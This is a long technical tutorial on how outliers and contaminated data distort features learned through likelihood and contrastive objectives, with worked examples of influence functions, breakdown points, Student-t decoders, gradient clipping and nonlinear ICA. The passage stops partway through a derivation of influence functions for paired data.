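# Learning representations from contaminated data: why likelihood and contrastive objectives are fragile to outliers, and the robust alternatives

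## Outliers, contaminated data and what it means for a representation to be robust

Representation learning trains a network to turn raw data, such as images, sound or text, into vectors of numbers. An input's vector is its representation, and the vector's entries are features. Later tasks use these vectors in place of the raw data. For instance, a hospital might train a network on a large archive of unlabelled scans, then build a diagnostic classifier on the features with only a few hundred labelled cases. Archives of that size nearly always contain some samples that do not belong, and any distortion these samples cause in the features carries over to every later task.

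Robust statistics is the study of estimation methods that still work when some observations are wrong. It goes back to a 1964 paper, reprinted as Huber (1992), *Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter*, and to Frank Hampel's 1968 doctoral thesis, which introduced the influence function. Most of the vocabulary for judging how robust a training objective is comes from this field.

### How a training objective shapes the features

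A network is a function with many adjustable numbers, its parameters θ. To train it, a program repeatedly computes a loss for each sample in a small batch, finds the gradient of the summed loss (the direction in which it rises fastest), and moves the parameters slightly in the opposite direction. A sample affects the features only through its own term in that sum, so the choice of loss determines how much influence one sample can have.

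Many losses come from a likelihood. A probabilistic model assigns a density p(x; θ) to every possible input x, and the likelihood of a dataset is the product of these densities over its samples. Maximum likelihood estimation picks the θ that maximizes this product, which is the same as minimizing the average of −log p(x; θ) over the samples.

This amounts to minimising the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. If g(x) is the density that generates the data, the divergence from data to model is

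KL(data ‖ model) = ∫ g(x) log g(x) dx − ∫ g(x) log p(x; θ) dx.

The first integral does not involve θ, so only the second matters for training. Since g is unknown, we approximate it with the N observed samples, each weighted 1/N, and the second term becomes the average of −log p(x; θ). Futami, Sato and Sugiyama (2017), in *Variational Inference based on Robust Divergences*, explain that maximum likelihood is sensitive to outliers because it gives stray samples the same weight as any others. The loss also grows without bound as a sample's model density falls, from 2.3 at a density of 0.1 to 23 at 10⁻¹⁰. Moving the model towards a stray sample can therefore reduce the average loss even if the fit to ordinary samples gets slightly worse.

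Contrastive learning trains a network to tell pairs of related samples, such as a video frame and its sound, from randomly shuffled pairs, without explicitly modelling the density of the data. Sasaki and Takenouchi (2021), in *Representation learning for maximization of MI, nonlinear ICA and nonlinear subspaces*, describe popular contrastive losses as estimates of a density ratio, the joint density of two paired samples divided by the product of their separate densities. They also point out that logistic regression, a common way to solve this classification problem, is maximum likelihood applied to the label "true pair" or "shuffled pair". The concern about outliers in maximum likelihood therefore applies to contrastive learning too.

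### The contamination model

The standard description of imperfect data is Huber's contamination model:

data density = (1 − ε) · target density + ε · outlier density.

The target distribution is the distribution of the clean data we want to learn, and ε is the fraction of samples that come from somewhere else. Maximum likelihood fits the distribution that generated the whole training set, so a flexible enough model trained on enough data will reproduce the outliers too.

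In *Robust contrastive learning and nonlinear ICA in the presence of outliers* (2019), Sasaki, Takenouchi and colleagues applied this model to learned features. They let ε vary with circumstances, since one stretch of a recording may be much noisier than the next. For small ε, they found that the error in the features depends on the ratio of outlier density to target density, which is largest when the outliers lie in the tails of the target. From here on, "outlier" means a contaminating sample that lies where the target distribution has very low density. With paired data, contamination may affect only one member of a pair or both, and they analyse both cases.

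Some authors assume stronger contamination than a random mixture. Loh's *Short course on robust statistics* (2025) describes an adversary who inspects the clean sample and then replaces any fraction ε of it. *Robust Score Matching* (Schwank, McCormack and Drton, 2025) likewise allows arbitrary changes to a fraction ε of the observations, and distinguishes this from cellwise contamination, which affects single entries of an observation, such as the reading from one faulty sensor out of fifty. Deliberately planted samples can also lie within the bulk of the data, where arguments that rely on outliers having low density do not apply.

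### Five kinds of bad or odd sample

People use the word "outlier" for several different things, and a method that deals with one of them may do nothing for another.

| Kind of sample | Example | What departs from the target distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Far-off input | A photograph of a dog among handwritten digits | The input, by a wide margin |
| Corrupted input | A digit with added noise or pixelation | The input, by a small margin |
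| Wrong label | A picture of a car with the label "truck" | The link between input and label |
| False positive pair | A video frame with an unrelated soundtrack | The link between the two members of the pair |
| Rare valid example | An ordinary object from an unusual angle | Nothing |

Four of these rows follow the taxonomy in *Dissecting Sample Hardness* (Seedat, Imrie and van der Schaar, 2024). The false positive pair, two samples presented as related views that share no relevant information, arises only in contrastive learning and is not in that taxonomy. It resembles a wrong label more than a strange input, because each part looks normal on its own and only the joint density, of input and label or of the two views, is low. Checking the density of the inputs alone will therefore miss both faults.

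A rare valid example is a low-density sample that belongs to the target distribution. Seedat and colleagues formally define outliers as samples outside the range of inputs that the target can produce, while rare valid examples fall inside it. They treat outliers as candidates for removal, but say that rare valid examples should not necessarily be removed and that it may be worth collecting more of them. Nobody observes the target's true range, so on a finite dataset both kinds appear as samples that the model fits badly. An objective that reduces the weight of such samples, as those based on the β- and γ-divergences do, can suppress both.

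An experiment can only distinguish atypical examples from noisy ones if it is known which are which. *A Tale Of Two Long Tails* (2021) therefore built training sets with known groups of 60% typical, 20% atypical and 20% noisy examples. This is good practice for testing any robust method, because a test with only typical and noisy examples cannot show whether the method harms atypical ones.

### Measuring robustness with a mean and a median

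The numbers 3, 4, 6, 7 and 10 have a mean and a median of 6. If a typing error turns the 10 into 1,000, the mean rises to 204 but the median stays at 6.

The influence function makes this contrast exact. It gives the change in an estimate per unit of contamination placed at a single point x, in the limit of small contamination. Marusic, Avella Medina and Rush (2025), in *A theoretical framework for M-posteriors*, write it for an estimator T and a distribution F as

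IF(x) = lim (ε → 0) [T((1 − ε)F + ε·(point mass at x)) − T(F)] / ε.

The influence function of the mean is x minus the mean, which grows in size without limit as x moves away from the mean. For the median of a smooth distribution, it is plus or minus 1/(2f), where f is the density at the median. With a standard normal distribution that gives about ±1.25, however far away x is. Adding a sixth number to the five moves the median from 6 to 6.5, whether the new number is 1,000 or a million. The mean rises to about 172 with 1,000 and to about 166,672 with a million.

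An estimator is B-robust if its influence function is bounded wherever the outlier lies. The B stands for bias, because the bound also limits the approximate bias under a small amount of contamination. The median is B-robust, but the mean is not. The approximation is fairly accurate for the median. For a standard normal target with 10% contamination, it gives a maximum shift of 0.125, while the exact worst case, from a formula in Loh's notes, is 0.140.

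Marusic and colleagues also state that, for any estimator that minimises an average loss, the influence function is the gradient of the loss at x multiplied by a matrix that does not depend on x. A training objective with a bounded per-sample gradient therefore gives a B-robust estimator. This result assumes a well-behaved minimum, but deep networks have many equivalent minima, so for them a bounded influence function suggests robustness without guaranteeing it.

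A redescending estimator has an influence function that falls to zero as an outlier moves far from the centre. Neither the mean nor the median has this property. An outlier of a million affects the median exactly as much as one of 1,000. Multiplying each deviation d from the centre by a weight that decays quickly, such as exp(−d²/2σ²), is one way to make an estimator redescend. With σ = 3, a point 3 units away contributes 1.8, a point 10 units away contributes 0.04, and a point 994 units away contributes practically nothing. *Weak Moment Methods for Statistical Inference* (Labouriau, 2026) builds estimators from weights of this type. A large σ recovers the classical estimator where one exists, and a small σ gives more robustness.

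Redescending is not simply a stronger form of B-robustness. *Affine Invariant Divergences associated with Composite Scores and its Applications* (2013) notes that a redescending estimator need not have the smallest possible worst-case influence, and vice versa.

Influence functions describe the effect of small contamination. For large contamination, the usual measure is the breakdown point, the smallest fraction of the sample that can drive the estimate to infinity when replaced by arbitrary values. One bad number out of five is enough for the mean, so its breakdown point is 1/5, and in a large sample it is practically zero. For the median, replacing 7 and 10 with 1,000 still leaves 6 in the middle, but replacing 6 as well moves the median to 1,000. Its breakdown point is therefore 3/5 here and tends to one half in large samples. (Loh uses the largest fraction of bad values that an estimator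 tolerates, which gives 0 and 2/5 for the same data.) In simple one-dimensional problems, a bounded gradient also guarantees a breakdown point of one half. Marusic and colleagues warn that this does not hold in general in higher dimensions, which is the setting for all neural networks.

Robustness reduces efficiency on clean data. Efficiency is how well an estimator uses clean data compared with maximum likelihood, usually expressed as a ratio of variances. The mean is the maximum likelihood estimate for the centre of a normal distribution, so its efficiency there is 100%. In large samples, the median's variance is π/2 times the mean's, so its efficiency is about 64%, and it needs about 157 clean observations to match the mean's precision with 100. The five clean numbers don't show this difference because their mean and median are both 6. It appears only over repeated samples.

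Huber's proposal lies between the two. It treats small deviations as the mean does and clips large ones at a threshold k. The best k depends on the expected fraction of contamination, ε. The equation in Loh's notes gives a k of about 1.40 standard deviations for ε = 5% and 1.14 for ε = 10%. This k is an early example of a robustness parameter, which sets how strongly an objective downweights poorly fitted samples.

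Loh lists several reasons why deleting outliers first and then training as usual often fails. One is that outliers are hard to recognise without an estimate that is already robust. In the example of five numbers, the sample that includes 1,000 has a mean of 204 and a standard deviation of 445, so the bad value lies only 1.8 standard deviations from the mean. A rule that removes everything beyond three standard deviations would keep it.

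### Two senses of fragility

A training objective can be fragile in two ways, and a remedy for one may leave the other untouched.

One way a method can fail to be robust is through unbounded influence, where a single sample can move the parameters any distance if it lies far enough out. The mean fails in this way. In a network, the influence of an outlier depends on the architecture as well as the loss. Futami and colleagues studied networks fitted by variational inference, an approximate Bayesian method. In classification, they found that a far-off input has unbounded influence with ReLU activations, which grow in proportion to positive inputs, and bounded influence with tanh activations, which stay between −1 and 1.

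The other is a concentrated gradient, where every sample's influence is limited but a few samples still account for most of the gradient. The gradient share of a group of samples is the fraction of the summed gradient magnitude in a training step that comes from that group. Consider a two-class classifier with the usual cross-entropy loss. The gradient with respect to the network's output has magnitude 1 minus the probability that the model gives to the recorded label, so it can never exceed 1. Suppose a batch holds 95 correctly labelled samples, each with probability 0.98 for its label, and 5 mislabelled ones, each with probability 0.02. The correctly labelled samples contribute 95 × 0.02 = 1.9 and the mislabelled ones contribute 5 × 0.98 = 4.9, so the mislabelled 5% of the batch has a gradient share of 4.9 / 6.8, or about 72%.

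The share tends to grow during training because the gradients of well-fitted samples shrink. A large share does not always mean a large net gradient, since gradients that point in different directions partly cancel. Rare valid examples can also have a large share because the network has not learned them yet.

### How to score the features

Everything so far concerns parameters, but two networks with quite different parameters can compute equally useful features. To find out whether contaminated training data have harmed a representation, one has to evaluate the features themselves, normally on clean test data.

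The most direct way to score a representation is to generate hidden sources, mix them through a nonlinear function, and check whether the learned features match the originals. Sasaki and Takenouchi did this with ten hidden time series mixed through a random neural network. They trained on contaminated data, then computed the mean absolute correlation between features and sources on 50,000 clean test points. Because the features come out in no fixed order, they first paired features with sources in the way that gave the highest score. A value near 1 means good recovery. But correlation measures only linear relationships, so a feature that captures its source through a curve can score too low. The larger limitation is that the sources are rarely known in real datasets.

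For real data, the common substitute is a linear classifier on frozen features. The experimenter stops training the network, computes its features for a labelled dataset, and fits a linear model to predict the labels from them. Because the classifier is so simple, its accuracy mostly reflects how well the features already separate the classes. The score covers only the distinctions that the labels draw. Average accuracy can also stay high even when the features no longer distinguish a small class, so per-class accuracy is worth reporting too.

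The remaining option is to test the features on the downstream task they are meant for. For example, Sasaki, Takenouchi and colleagues used their features to look for causal relationships in brain-imaging data. This comes closest to measuring what a user cares about, but the score is the hardest to interpret. If the task involves further training of the whole network, that training can repair some of the damage from contamination or add new errors, and the final score does not separate these effects.

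## How to tell whether a likelihood objective is exposed to outliers

Whether a likelihood objective is exposed to outliers depends on how large the gradient of a single sample can become. We can usually work this out on paper before training. In a simple model, it depends only on the chosen density, but in a deep network it also depends on the layers.

### From the cost of a sample to its influence

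The cost of a sample under maximum likelihood, −log p(x; θ), has no upper limit, but training follows the slope of this cost, not its height. Statisticians call the slope of the log-density the score, s(x; θ) = ∂ log p(x; θ)/∂θ. At the maximum likelihood estimate, the scores of all N samples sum to zero:

s(x₁; θ) + s(x₂; θ) + … + s(x_N; θ) = 0.

Every sample enters this equation with the same weight, however badly the model fits it.

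The influence function follows from the same equation. If a fraction ε of the data sits at a single point x, the equation becomes

(1 − ε) · E[s(X; θ)] + ε · s(x; θ) = 0,

where E is the average over clean data. Differentiating with respect to ε at ε = 0 gives

IF(x) = J⁻¹ s(x; θ), with J = −E[∂s/∂θ].

The matrix J is the curvature of the average cost. When the general rule for average losses is applied to −log p, the influence of a point x is proportional to its score, so the likelihood is exposed to outliers if the score grows without limit as x moves away from the data.

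### A worked example

Suppose that 95 samples come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and five outliers lie at x = 20. We fit a normal distribution with variance fixed at 1, so only the mean μ is free. For simplicity, assume the 95 ordinary samples average exactly 0.

The loss on each sample x is ½ log(2π) + (x − μ)²/2. At μ = 0, the loss averages about 1.4 nats for an ordinary sample (a nat is the unit of loss when logarithms are natural) and is about 201 nats for an outlier. The five outliers make up 88% of the total loss.

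The score is x − μ. At μ = 0, each outlier has a score of 20, while ordinary scores have an average size of 0.80. In size, the outliers' scores total 100 and the ordinary samples' scores total 76, so the outliers' gradient share is about 57%. Their effect on the direction of the step is even greater, because the ordinary scores have both signs and cancel out.

The scores sum to zero at μ = (95 × 0 + 5 × 20)/100 = 1. Moving the mean from 0 to 1 raises the negative log-likelihood of the ordinary samples by 47.5 nats and lowers that of the outliers by 97.5 nats. The influence function gives the same shift, since J is 1 here, IF(20) = 20, and 5% contamination moves the mean by 0.05 × 20 = 1. With the outliers at 200, the fitted mean would be 10.

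If the variance is also fitted, the best fit has a standard deviation of about 4.5. The loss is then only 11.5 nats on an outlier and 2.5 nats on an ordinary sample. Because a model can lower the loss on outliers by widening its distribution to cover them, a moderate final loss is weak evidence that the data were clean.

### Which densities are exposed

The loss can be unbounded even when the score is bounded. This table compares four densities of unit scale at a deviation r = x − μ.

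| Density | Cost for r ≥ 0, up to a constant | Score at r = 2 | Score at r = 20 | Score as r grows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | r²/2 | 2 | 20 | Grows without limit |
| Logistic | r + 2 log(1 + e⁻ʳ) | 0.76 | 1.00 | Levels off at 1 |
| Laplace | r | 1 | 1 | Stays at 1 |
| Student-t, 4 degrees of freedom | 2.5 log(1 + r²/4) | 1.25 | 0.25 | Falls to zero |

All four losses are unbounded, but only the Gaussian has an unbounded score. The maximum likelihood estimate of a Laplace distribution's centre is the sample median, which is B-robust, and the Student-t score is redescending.

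Ghosh and Jana (2026), in *Provably robust learning of regression neural networks using β-divergences*, extend this comparison to networks that predict a number y from an input x. Such a model treats y as the network's output plus a random error. If the errors are Gaussian, maximum likelihood amounts to minimising the mean squared error. They study log-concave error densities, which include the first three rows of the table but not the Student-t. They prove that an extreme value of y has bounded influence on the network exactly when the density has exponential tails, as the logistic and Laplace densities do. Its influence on the estimated size of the errors is unbounded for every density in the class.

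They also show that standard likelihood training has a breakdown point of zero, like the mean. Both results apply to the network's predictions as well as its weights. But the theory describes the best possible fit, and a real training run may stop well short of it.

### Gaussian decoders and shrinking variances

A variational autoencoder (VAE) learns features with two networks. An encoder turns an input into a short vector z, which serves as the representation, and a decoder turns z into a distribution over possible inputs. For continuous data, the decoder is usually Gaussian, and each entry x of the input costs

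(x − μ(z))² / 2σ²(z) + ½ log(2πσ²(z)).

With a fixed variance, the Gaussian negative log-likelihood amounts to the squared error, which diffusion models also minimise. If the decoder learns the variance, the score for the mean is (x − μ)/σ², which can be very large even for a small error when σ is small. An error of 0.1 adds 0.005 nats to the loss at σ = 1 and 5,000 nats at σ = 0.001. Training can still push σ down, because reducing it from 1 to 0.001 lowers the loss on a perfectly reconstructed entry by 6.9 nats.

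Takahashi, Iwata and colleagues called this the zero-variance problem in *Student-t Variational Autoencoder for Robust Density Estimation* (2018). They trained a Gaussian VAE on three-dimensional network-traffic data and saw the loss jump at epoch 983, mostly on samples whose decoded variance was nearly zero. They attribute the problem to tight clusters in the data, where the variance shrinks during training. An ordinary sample in such a cluster can therefore produce a gradient as large as an outlier's.

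They addressed this by changing the density. They treated the inverse variance as unknown, gave it a Gamma distribution that depends on z, and averaged over it analytically, which produces a Student-t decoder. The network sets the decoder's centre, scale and degrees of freedom separately for each z. Low degrees of freedom give heavy tails, and the density approaches a Gaussian as they increase.

On three of their five datasets, the Gaussian VAE trained unstably and the Student-t VAE fitted the test data much better. On one of these, a thyroid dataset, the Student-t VAE had a test log-likelihood of 69.5, compared with 15.5 for the Gaussian VAE. On the other two datasets, the Gaussian VAE trained stably and did about as well as the Student-t VAE. Changing the batch size or learning rate did not close the gap on the network-traffic data, which suggests that the objective caused the problem,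 not the optimiser.

A heavy-tailed likelihood also helps in regression, but it doesn't always prevent a large increase in error. Futami and colleagues added outliers to the inputs and targets of 20% of the training samples. On a power-plant dataset, the test error rose from 4.41 to 9.97 for a network with a Gaussian likelihood, but only from 4.43 to 4.56 with a Student-t likelihood. On a smaller dataset about concrete, the error with the Student-t likelihood still rose from 7.34 to 11.1.

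### Why ReLU networks have unbounded influence

By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss with respect to a network's weights is the gradient of the loss with respect to the output times the gradient of the output with respect to the weights. The second factor can grow with the input even if the first is bounded.

Take a regression network with one hidden unit, f(x) = W₂ φ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂, and a Gaussian likelihood. The score for a weight W is proportional to

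(y − f(x)) · ∂f(x)/∂W.

If φ is the ReLU function and the unit is active, ∂f/∂W₁ is W₂x and ∂f/∂W₂ is W₁x + b₁. Both grow linearly with x, and so does the error y − f(x) if y is fixed. With both weights at 1, both biases at 0 and y = 0, the gradient for each weight has size 4 at x = 2 and 400 at x = 20. If φ is tanh, ∂f/∂W₂ never exceeds 1 in size and ∂f/∂W₁ falls to zero as x grows, so an extreme x has bounded influence. An extreme y still has unbounded influence, because tanh does not limit y − f(x).

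Futami and colleagues derived these results for ordinary variational inference, which learns a distribution over the weights instead of a single value for each weight. The influence function contains the score averaged over that distribution, and in their analysis this average behaves much like the score in maximum likelihood. They checked the results numerically by moving one feature of one training sample further and further out. With ReLU, the effect on the log-likelihood of a test sample grew without limit. An outlier that switches off every ReLU unit in a layer has no such effect, because the result requires an active unit.

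### Classifiers

A classifier computes one number per class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. The cross-entropy loss is the negative log of the probability given to the recorded label. *rSDNet* (Jana and Ghosh, 2026) starts from the fact that minimising this loss is maximum likelihood estimation for a multinomial model. Language models apply the same loss to every token.

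The gradient for the logit of class j is pⱼ − yⱼ, where pⱼ is the predicted probability and yⱼ is 1 for the recorded class and 0 for the others. As in the two-class case, its size never exceeds 1. But the gradient for the last layer's weights for class j is (pⱼ − yⱼ) multiplied by the feature vector h, and in a ReLU network h can be arbitrarily long. Suppose a well-fitted sample has a logit gradient of size 0.02 and a feature vector of length 10, while an outlier has a logit gradient of size 0.99 and a feature vector of length 1,000. The weight gradient has size 0.2 for the well-fitted sample and 990 for the outlier, which is about 5,000 times as large.

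A far-off input has this effect only if the classifier gets it wrong. In a two-class model with a single weight of 1 and no bias, an input of 20 labeled "positive" has a gradient of practically zero, because the model already gives that label a probability of almost 1. An input of −20 with the same label has a gradient of about 20. Similarly, Jana and Ghosh show that strange inputs have no influence if their labels follow the true class probabilities and the network already matches those probabilities everywhere. They add that this rarely holds in practice, even for highly expressive networks.

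The limited input range of many datasets, such as pixels between 0 and 1, rules out infinitely distant samples but not harmful outliers. In *Robust Variational Autoencoder* (2019), Akrami, Joshi and colleagues replaced 10% of a set of handwritten digits with images of random noise, converted every pixel to black or white, and trained a standard VAE with a two-dimensional representation. The noise images strongly disturbed the arrangement of the digits in that space, although no pixel was out of range. The evidence is a visual comparison of plots, so it does not show how much less accurate a classifier trained on the representation would be.

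### What limits influence in practice

Many networks include something that limits the influence of outliers, even if their designers added it for another reason. The table lists the common protections and the faults each one protects against.

| Protection | Far-off input | Extreme regression target | Wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded activations, such as tanh | Bounded influence | No protection | No protection beyond the loss itself |
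| Normalised features | Bounded influence in the last layer of a classifier | No protection | No protection beyond the loss itself |
| Clipping the batch gradient | Smaller steps, same direction | Smaller steps, same direction | Smaller steps, same direction |
| Clipping each sample's gradient | Bounded influence | Bounded influence | Gradient share can stay large |
| Early stopping | No guarantee | No guarantee | Helps some networks |

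Bounded activations such as tanh limit the influence of outlying inputs, because a saturated tanh unit outputs a value near ±1 however extreme its input is. However, the network can then no longer distinguish those outliers from ordinary inputs. Futami and colleagues found that flipping one training label lowered the test log-likelihood by an average of 0.0023 with tanh and 0.0017 with ReLU, so tanh gave no protection against wrong labels.

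**Normalised features.** Layer normalisation rescales a layer's activations to a standard mean and variance for each sample. A vector of 512 normalised features has a length of at most about 23, which caps the gradient for the last layer of a classifier at about 32. (A learned scale after the normalisation can raise this cap.) *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (2025) proves that, in infinitely wide networks trained to convergence, a single such layer keeps the output bounded however far the input is from the training data. In toy experiments, the outputs of standard networks exploded far from the data. These results concern predictions on distant inputs, so they only indirectly support training on them. In regression, the residual y − f(x) remains unbounded.

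**Gradient clipping** usually shortens the average gradient of a batch when its length exceeds a threshold. In the Gaussian example, with all 100 samples in every batch, clipping would not change the final fit, because the clipped gradient is zero only where the unclipped one is, at μ = 1. With smaller batches, the fit would differ somewhat, because clipping would act mostly on the batches that contain outliers.

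Clipping each sample's gradient before averaging is much more effective. With a threshold of 1.4, the fitted mean in the example is about 0.09 instead of 1, because this is exactly Huber's estimator. Per-sample clipping used to require too much computation for most uses outside privacy protection, but Nobile and Grohs (2026) argue in *Robust and Fast Training via Per-Sample Clipping* that faster ways of computing per-sample gradient norms have made it practical. On the CIFAR-100 image dataset, per-sample clipping outperformed both unclipped training and ordinary clipping, even counting the extra computing time. When they trained a small GPT-2 language model by adding up gradients from several small batches before each update, clipping each small batch's gradient separately worked better than clipping the total and took almost no extra computation.

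These experiments test heavy-tailed gradient noise, where every sample belongs to the distribution of interest but some gradients are very large. The accompanying theorems guarantee progress on the average loss over the whole data distribution, including any outliers, so they do not guarantee a fit to the clean data. *Outlier-Robust Training of Machine Learning Models* (2025) notes that very few studies have examined how outliers affect the convergence of training algorithms. One variant it describes sets the threshold at a chosen quantile of the gradient norms. This threshold falls as the gradients of well-fitted samples shrink, whereas with a fixed threshold the outliers' share of the total gradient grows.

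Early stopping should reduce the effect of wrong labels, because networks often learn patterns shared by many samples before they memorise individual labels. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, tested this with 5,600 correctly labelled pictures of cats and dogs and 1,400 pictures of cars with random "cat" or "dog" labels. In small or shallow networks, the test error on cats and dogs eventually rose as the network memorised the cars. In larger, deeper convolutional networks, it hardly rose, and the best test performance came after the network had fitted every random label. The pattern persisted when they gave the random labels to some of the cats and dogs instead.

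Stopping early therefore helps such networks little, at least against random labels. But random labels have no common direction, unlike the five outliers at 20, so the result may not extend to outliers that all push the same way. The result is also only about test error on the original task, so we don't know whether memorising the cars made the features less useful for other tasks.

Where early stopping does help, its benefit depends on the rule for choosing when to stop. *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (2026) compares several rules on multilayer perceptrons. Stopping at the peak of a statistical complexity measure lost only 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points when up to 40% of labels were noisy, but as much as 60 points at higher noise rates. Stopping based on performance on held-out samples with noisy labels never lost more than a few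 points.

Noisy held-out labels can work because random label errors usually don't change how classifiers rank. Outliers, however, can change how likelihood models rank. If we start the Gaussian example at μ = −5, training passes through the correct value of 0 on its way to 1. The average loss on a held-out set with the same 5% of outliers is also lowest at 1, so we can't use it to decide to stop at 0. We could use the median loss per held-out sample, which is lowest near 0.

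## How to tell whether a contrastive objective is exposed to outliers

Contrastive learning trains a network on pairs, so a pair can be bad because either member is bad or because the two are wrongly matched. How far one bad pair can move the parameters depends mainly on whether the network's score for a pair is bounded. Even with a bounded score, a few bad pairs may account for most of the gradient.

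### Classifying true and shuffled pairs

Let x be a video frame and u a sound. One dataset pairs each frame with its own sound, and another contains shuffled pairs. The network computes features of x and of u and combines them into a score r(x, u), often their inner product. The modelled probability that a pair is true is σ(r) = 1/(1 + e⁻ʳ). Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is −log σ(r) for a true pair and −log(1 − σ(r)) for a shuffled one.

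True pairs follow the joint density p(x, u), and shuffled pairs follow p(x)p(u). If both datasets are the same size, the correct probability that a pair is true is p(x, u) / [p(x, u) + p(x)p(u)]. Setting this equal to σ(r) and solving for r gives

r(x, u) = log [ p(x, u) / (p(x)p(u)) ],

so the best classifier's score is the log of the density ratio. Suppose that 10% of frames show a dog, 10% of sounds are barks, and 8% of true pairs have both. Shuffling produces that combination 1% of the time. The density ratio is 8, the best score is log 8 ≈ 2.1, and the classifier should give such a pair a probability of 8/9 of being true.

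Sasaki and Takenouchi prove that if a score computed from the features matches the log density ratio exactly, the features keep all the information that x and u carry about each other. This guarantee does not apply if the random partners come from a different dataset, as they sometimes do in practice.

Two other common objectives estimate the same ratio. The Donsker–Varadhan objective, which comes from a lower bound on the mutual information between x and u, is

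−(average of r over true pairs) + log(average of eʳ over shuffled pairs).

InfoNCE, the standard contrastive loss, is a softmax cross-entropy that picks the true partner of a sample from among random ones.

With contamination, all three estimate the density ratio of the contaminated data, and the score changes most where true pairs are rarest. If 5% of the frames have a random soundtrack, the ratio for a dog with a bark falls only slightly, from 8 to 7.65. For a combination that almost never occurs, the ratio rises from 0.001 to about 0.051, and the best score moves from −6.9 to −3.0.

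Nagumo and Fujisawa (2025), in *Robust and Sparse Estimation of Unbounded Density Ratio under Heavy Contamination*, note that density-ratio estimates are often unstable where either density is small. They also show that the ratio can be unbounded even for clean data. For two normal distributions with mean 0 and variances 1 and ½, the ratio is about 5 at x = 2 and about 2,100 at x = 4. A very large score therefore does not by itself indicate contamination.

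### Nonlinear independent component analysis

Experiments that score features against hidden sources rely on nonlinear independent component analysis (ICA). This framework assumes the data are x = f(s), where s is a vector of hidden sources and f is an unknown invertible function that mixes them. The task is to recover s from x.

Assuming the sources are independent is not enough to identify them. Suppose we have two independent standard normal sources and rotate each point about the origin by an angle that depends on its distance from the origin. The rotated coordinates are again two independent standard normal variables, but each one mixes both sources, and the data don't show which pair is the original.

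An additional variable u can solve this problem if the sources are independent given u and their distribution changes with u. Time-contrastive learning cuts a recording into segments, uses the segment number as u, and trains a network to predict the segment from x. Permutation-contrastive learning uses the previous observation as u and trains a network to tell true pairs from shuffled ones.

With unlimited clean data and enough variation across u, the features recover the sources up to their order and an invertible function of each source. For a simpler class of source distributions, which includes Laplace distributions whose scale varies with u, the features recover a fixed function of each source, such as its absolute value, up to a linear transformation. The general proof by Sasaki and Takenouchi also requires u to have at least twice as many entries as x.

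### How outliers distort the recovered sources

Sasaki and colleagues worked out what happens to this recovery when the sources follow Huber's contamination model. Write p\*(s|u) for the target density of the sources, δ(s|u) for the outlier density and ε(u) for the contaminated fraction. For the simpler class of distributions and small ε, they prove that

A·h(x) + constant = q(s) + error(s),

where h(x) is the vector of learned features, A is an invertible matrix and q(s) contains the fixed functions of the sources. To first order in ε, the error is a weighted sum over several reference values uᵢ of

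ε(uᵢ) · δ(s|uᵢ)/p\*(s|uᵢ) − ε(u₀) · δ(s|u₀)/p\*(s|u₀).

The error is zero without outliers and largest for outliers in the tails of the target. The two terms cancel if ε times the ratio δ/p\* is the same for every u, so outliers cause harm when they distort some values of u more than others. The theorem assumes unlimited data and a network flexible enough to fit the contaminated density exactly. A similar result holds for more general source distributions, but the slope of the outlier density also matters there.

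The formula overstates the error in the tails. Its proof replaces log(1 + ε(δ/p\* − 1)) with ε(δ/p\* − 1), which is accurate only when ε times the ratio δ/p\* is small. When the ratio is large, the exact error grows only with its logarithm. For example, suppose the target is a Laplace distribution with scale 0.5, the outliers follow one with scale 3, and ε is 5%. At a source value of 5, the ratio is about 690, so the approximate term is 35 and the exact one is 3.6.

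This is still enough to ruin a feature. Consider a source that has a Laplace distribution with scale 0.5 in time segment A and scale 0.25 in time segment B. A classifier that predicts the segment learns the difference of log densities, log p(s|A) − log p(s|B). On clean data this equals 2|s| − 0.69, so the feature recovers |s| exactly. The next table shows the effect of adding the same 5% of outliers to both segments.

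| Source value | Feature from clean data | Feature with 5% outliers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| 1 | 1.31 | 1.19 |
| 2 | 3.31 | 1.48 |
| 3 | 5.31 | 0.57 |
| 5 | 9.31 | 0.03 |

As the source value moves away from the centre, the contaminated feature rises and then falls back to zero. It falls because nearly every sample far from the centre is an outlier in either segment, so the source value gives no evidence about which segment it came from. A source value of 5 gets the same feature as a value of about 0.36, and no later processing of this feature can separate them.

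In this example the damage affects few clean samples, because only 1.8% of those in segment A, and even fewer in segment B, lie beyond ±2. The damage can be much more widespread. With ten sources, 256 segments and 10% Laplace outliers, Sasaki and colleagues found that the correlation between features and sources fell to 0.63 under standard time contrastive learning. They drew each segment's scale at random, from zero upwards, and in a segment with a tiny scale the tails begin very close to the centre.

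### Influence functions for paired data

The theorem describes a perfect fit to the contaminated data, whereas influence functions apply to the parameters of a given model. Sasaki and Takenouchi derive them for two kinds of contamination:

- In one-sided contamination, x is an ordinary sample but its partner is an outlier ū, such as a normal video frame with a burst of static for sound.
- In two-sided contamination, both members are outliers, x̄ and ū, as when a damaged file spoils the picture and the sound together.

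Either way, the outliers also end up in the shuffled pairs, because shuffling reuses the same data. Under one-sided contamination, the static appears with random frames equally often among the true and shuffled pairs. The best score for these pairs is therefore 0, and training pushes their score towards it.

Let g(x, u) be the gradient of the score with respect to the parameters. For one-sided contamination, the influence of ū is a fixed matrix times an average over ordinary x:

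- logistic regression: average of [1 − 2σ(r(x, ū))] · g(x, ū)
- Donsker–Varadhan: average of [1 − exp r(x, ū)] · g(x, ū)

Both factors in square brackets are zero when the score is 0. For logistic regression, each bracketed factor always lies between −1 and 1, so only g can make the influence unbounded. With activations such as ReLU, g grows without limit as ū moves away, and the estimator is not B-robust.

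In the Donsker–Varadhan objective, the factor itself has no lower limit. Since eʳ is the density ratio, averaging eʳ·g over all x is the same as averaging g over the x that normally accompany ū. The influence is therefore the difference between the average gradient g over all x and the average over those that normally accompany ū. This difference can also grow without limit if g does.

Two-sided contamination adds more terms. For the Donsker–Varadhan objective, the influence is a fixed matrix times

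g(x̄, ū) + E[g(x, u)] − Eₓ[exp r(x, ū) · g(x, ū)] − Eᵤ[exp r(x̄, u) · g(x̄, u)],

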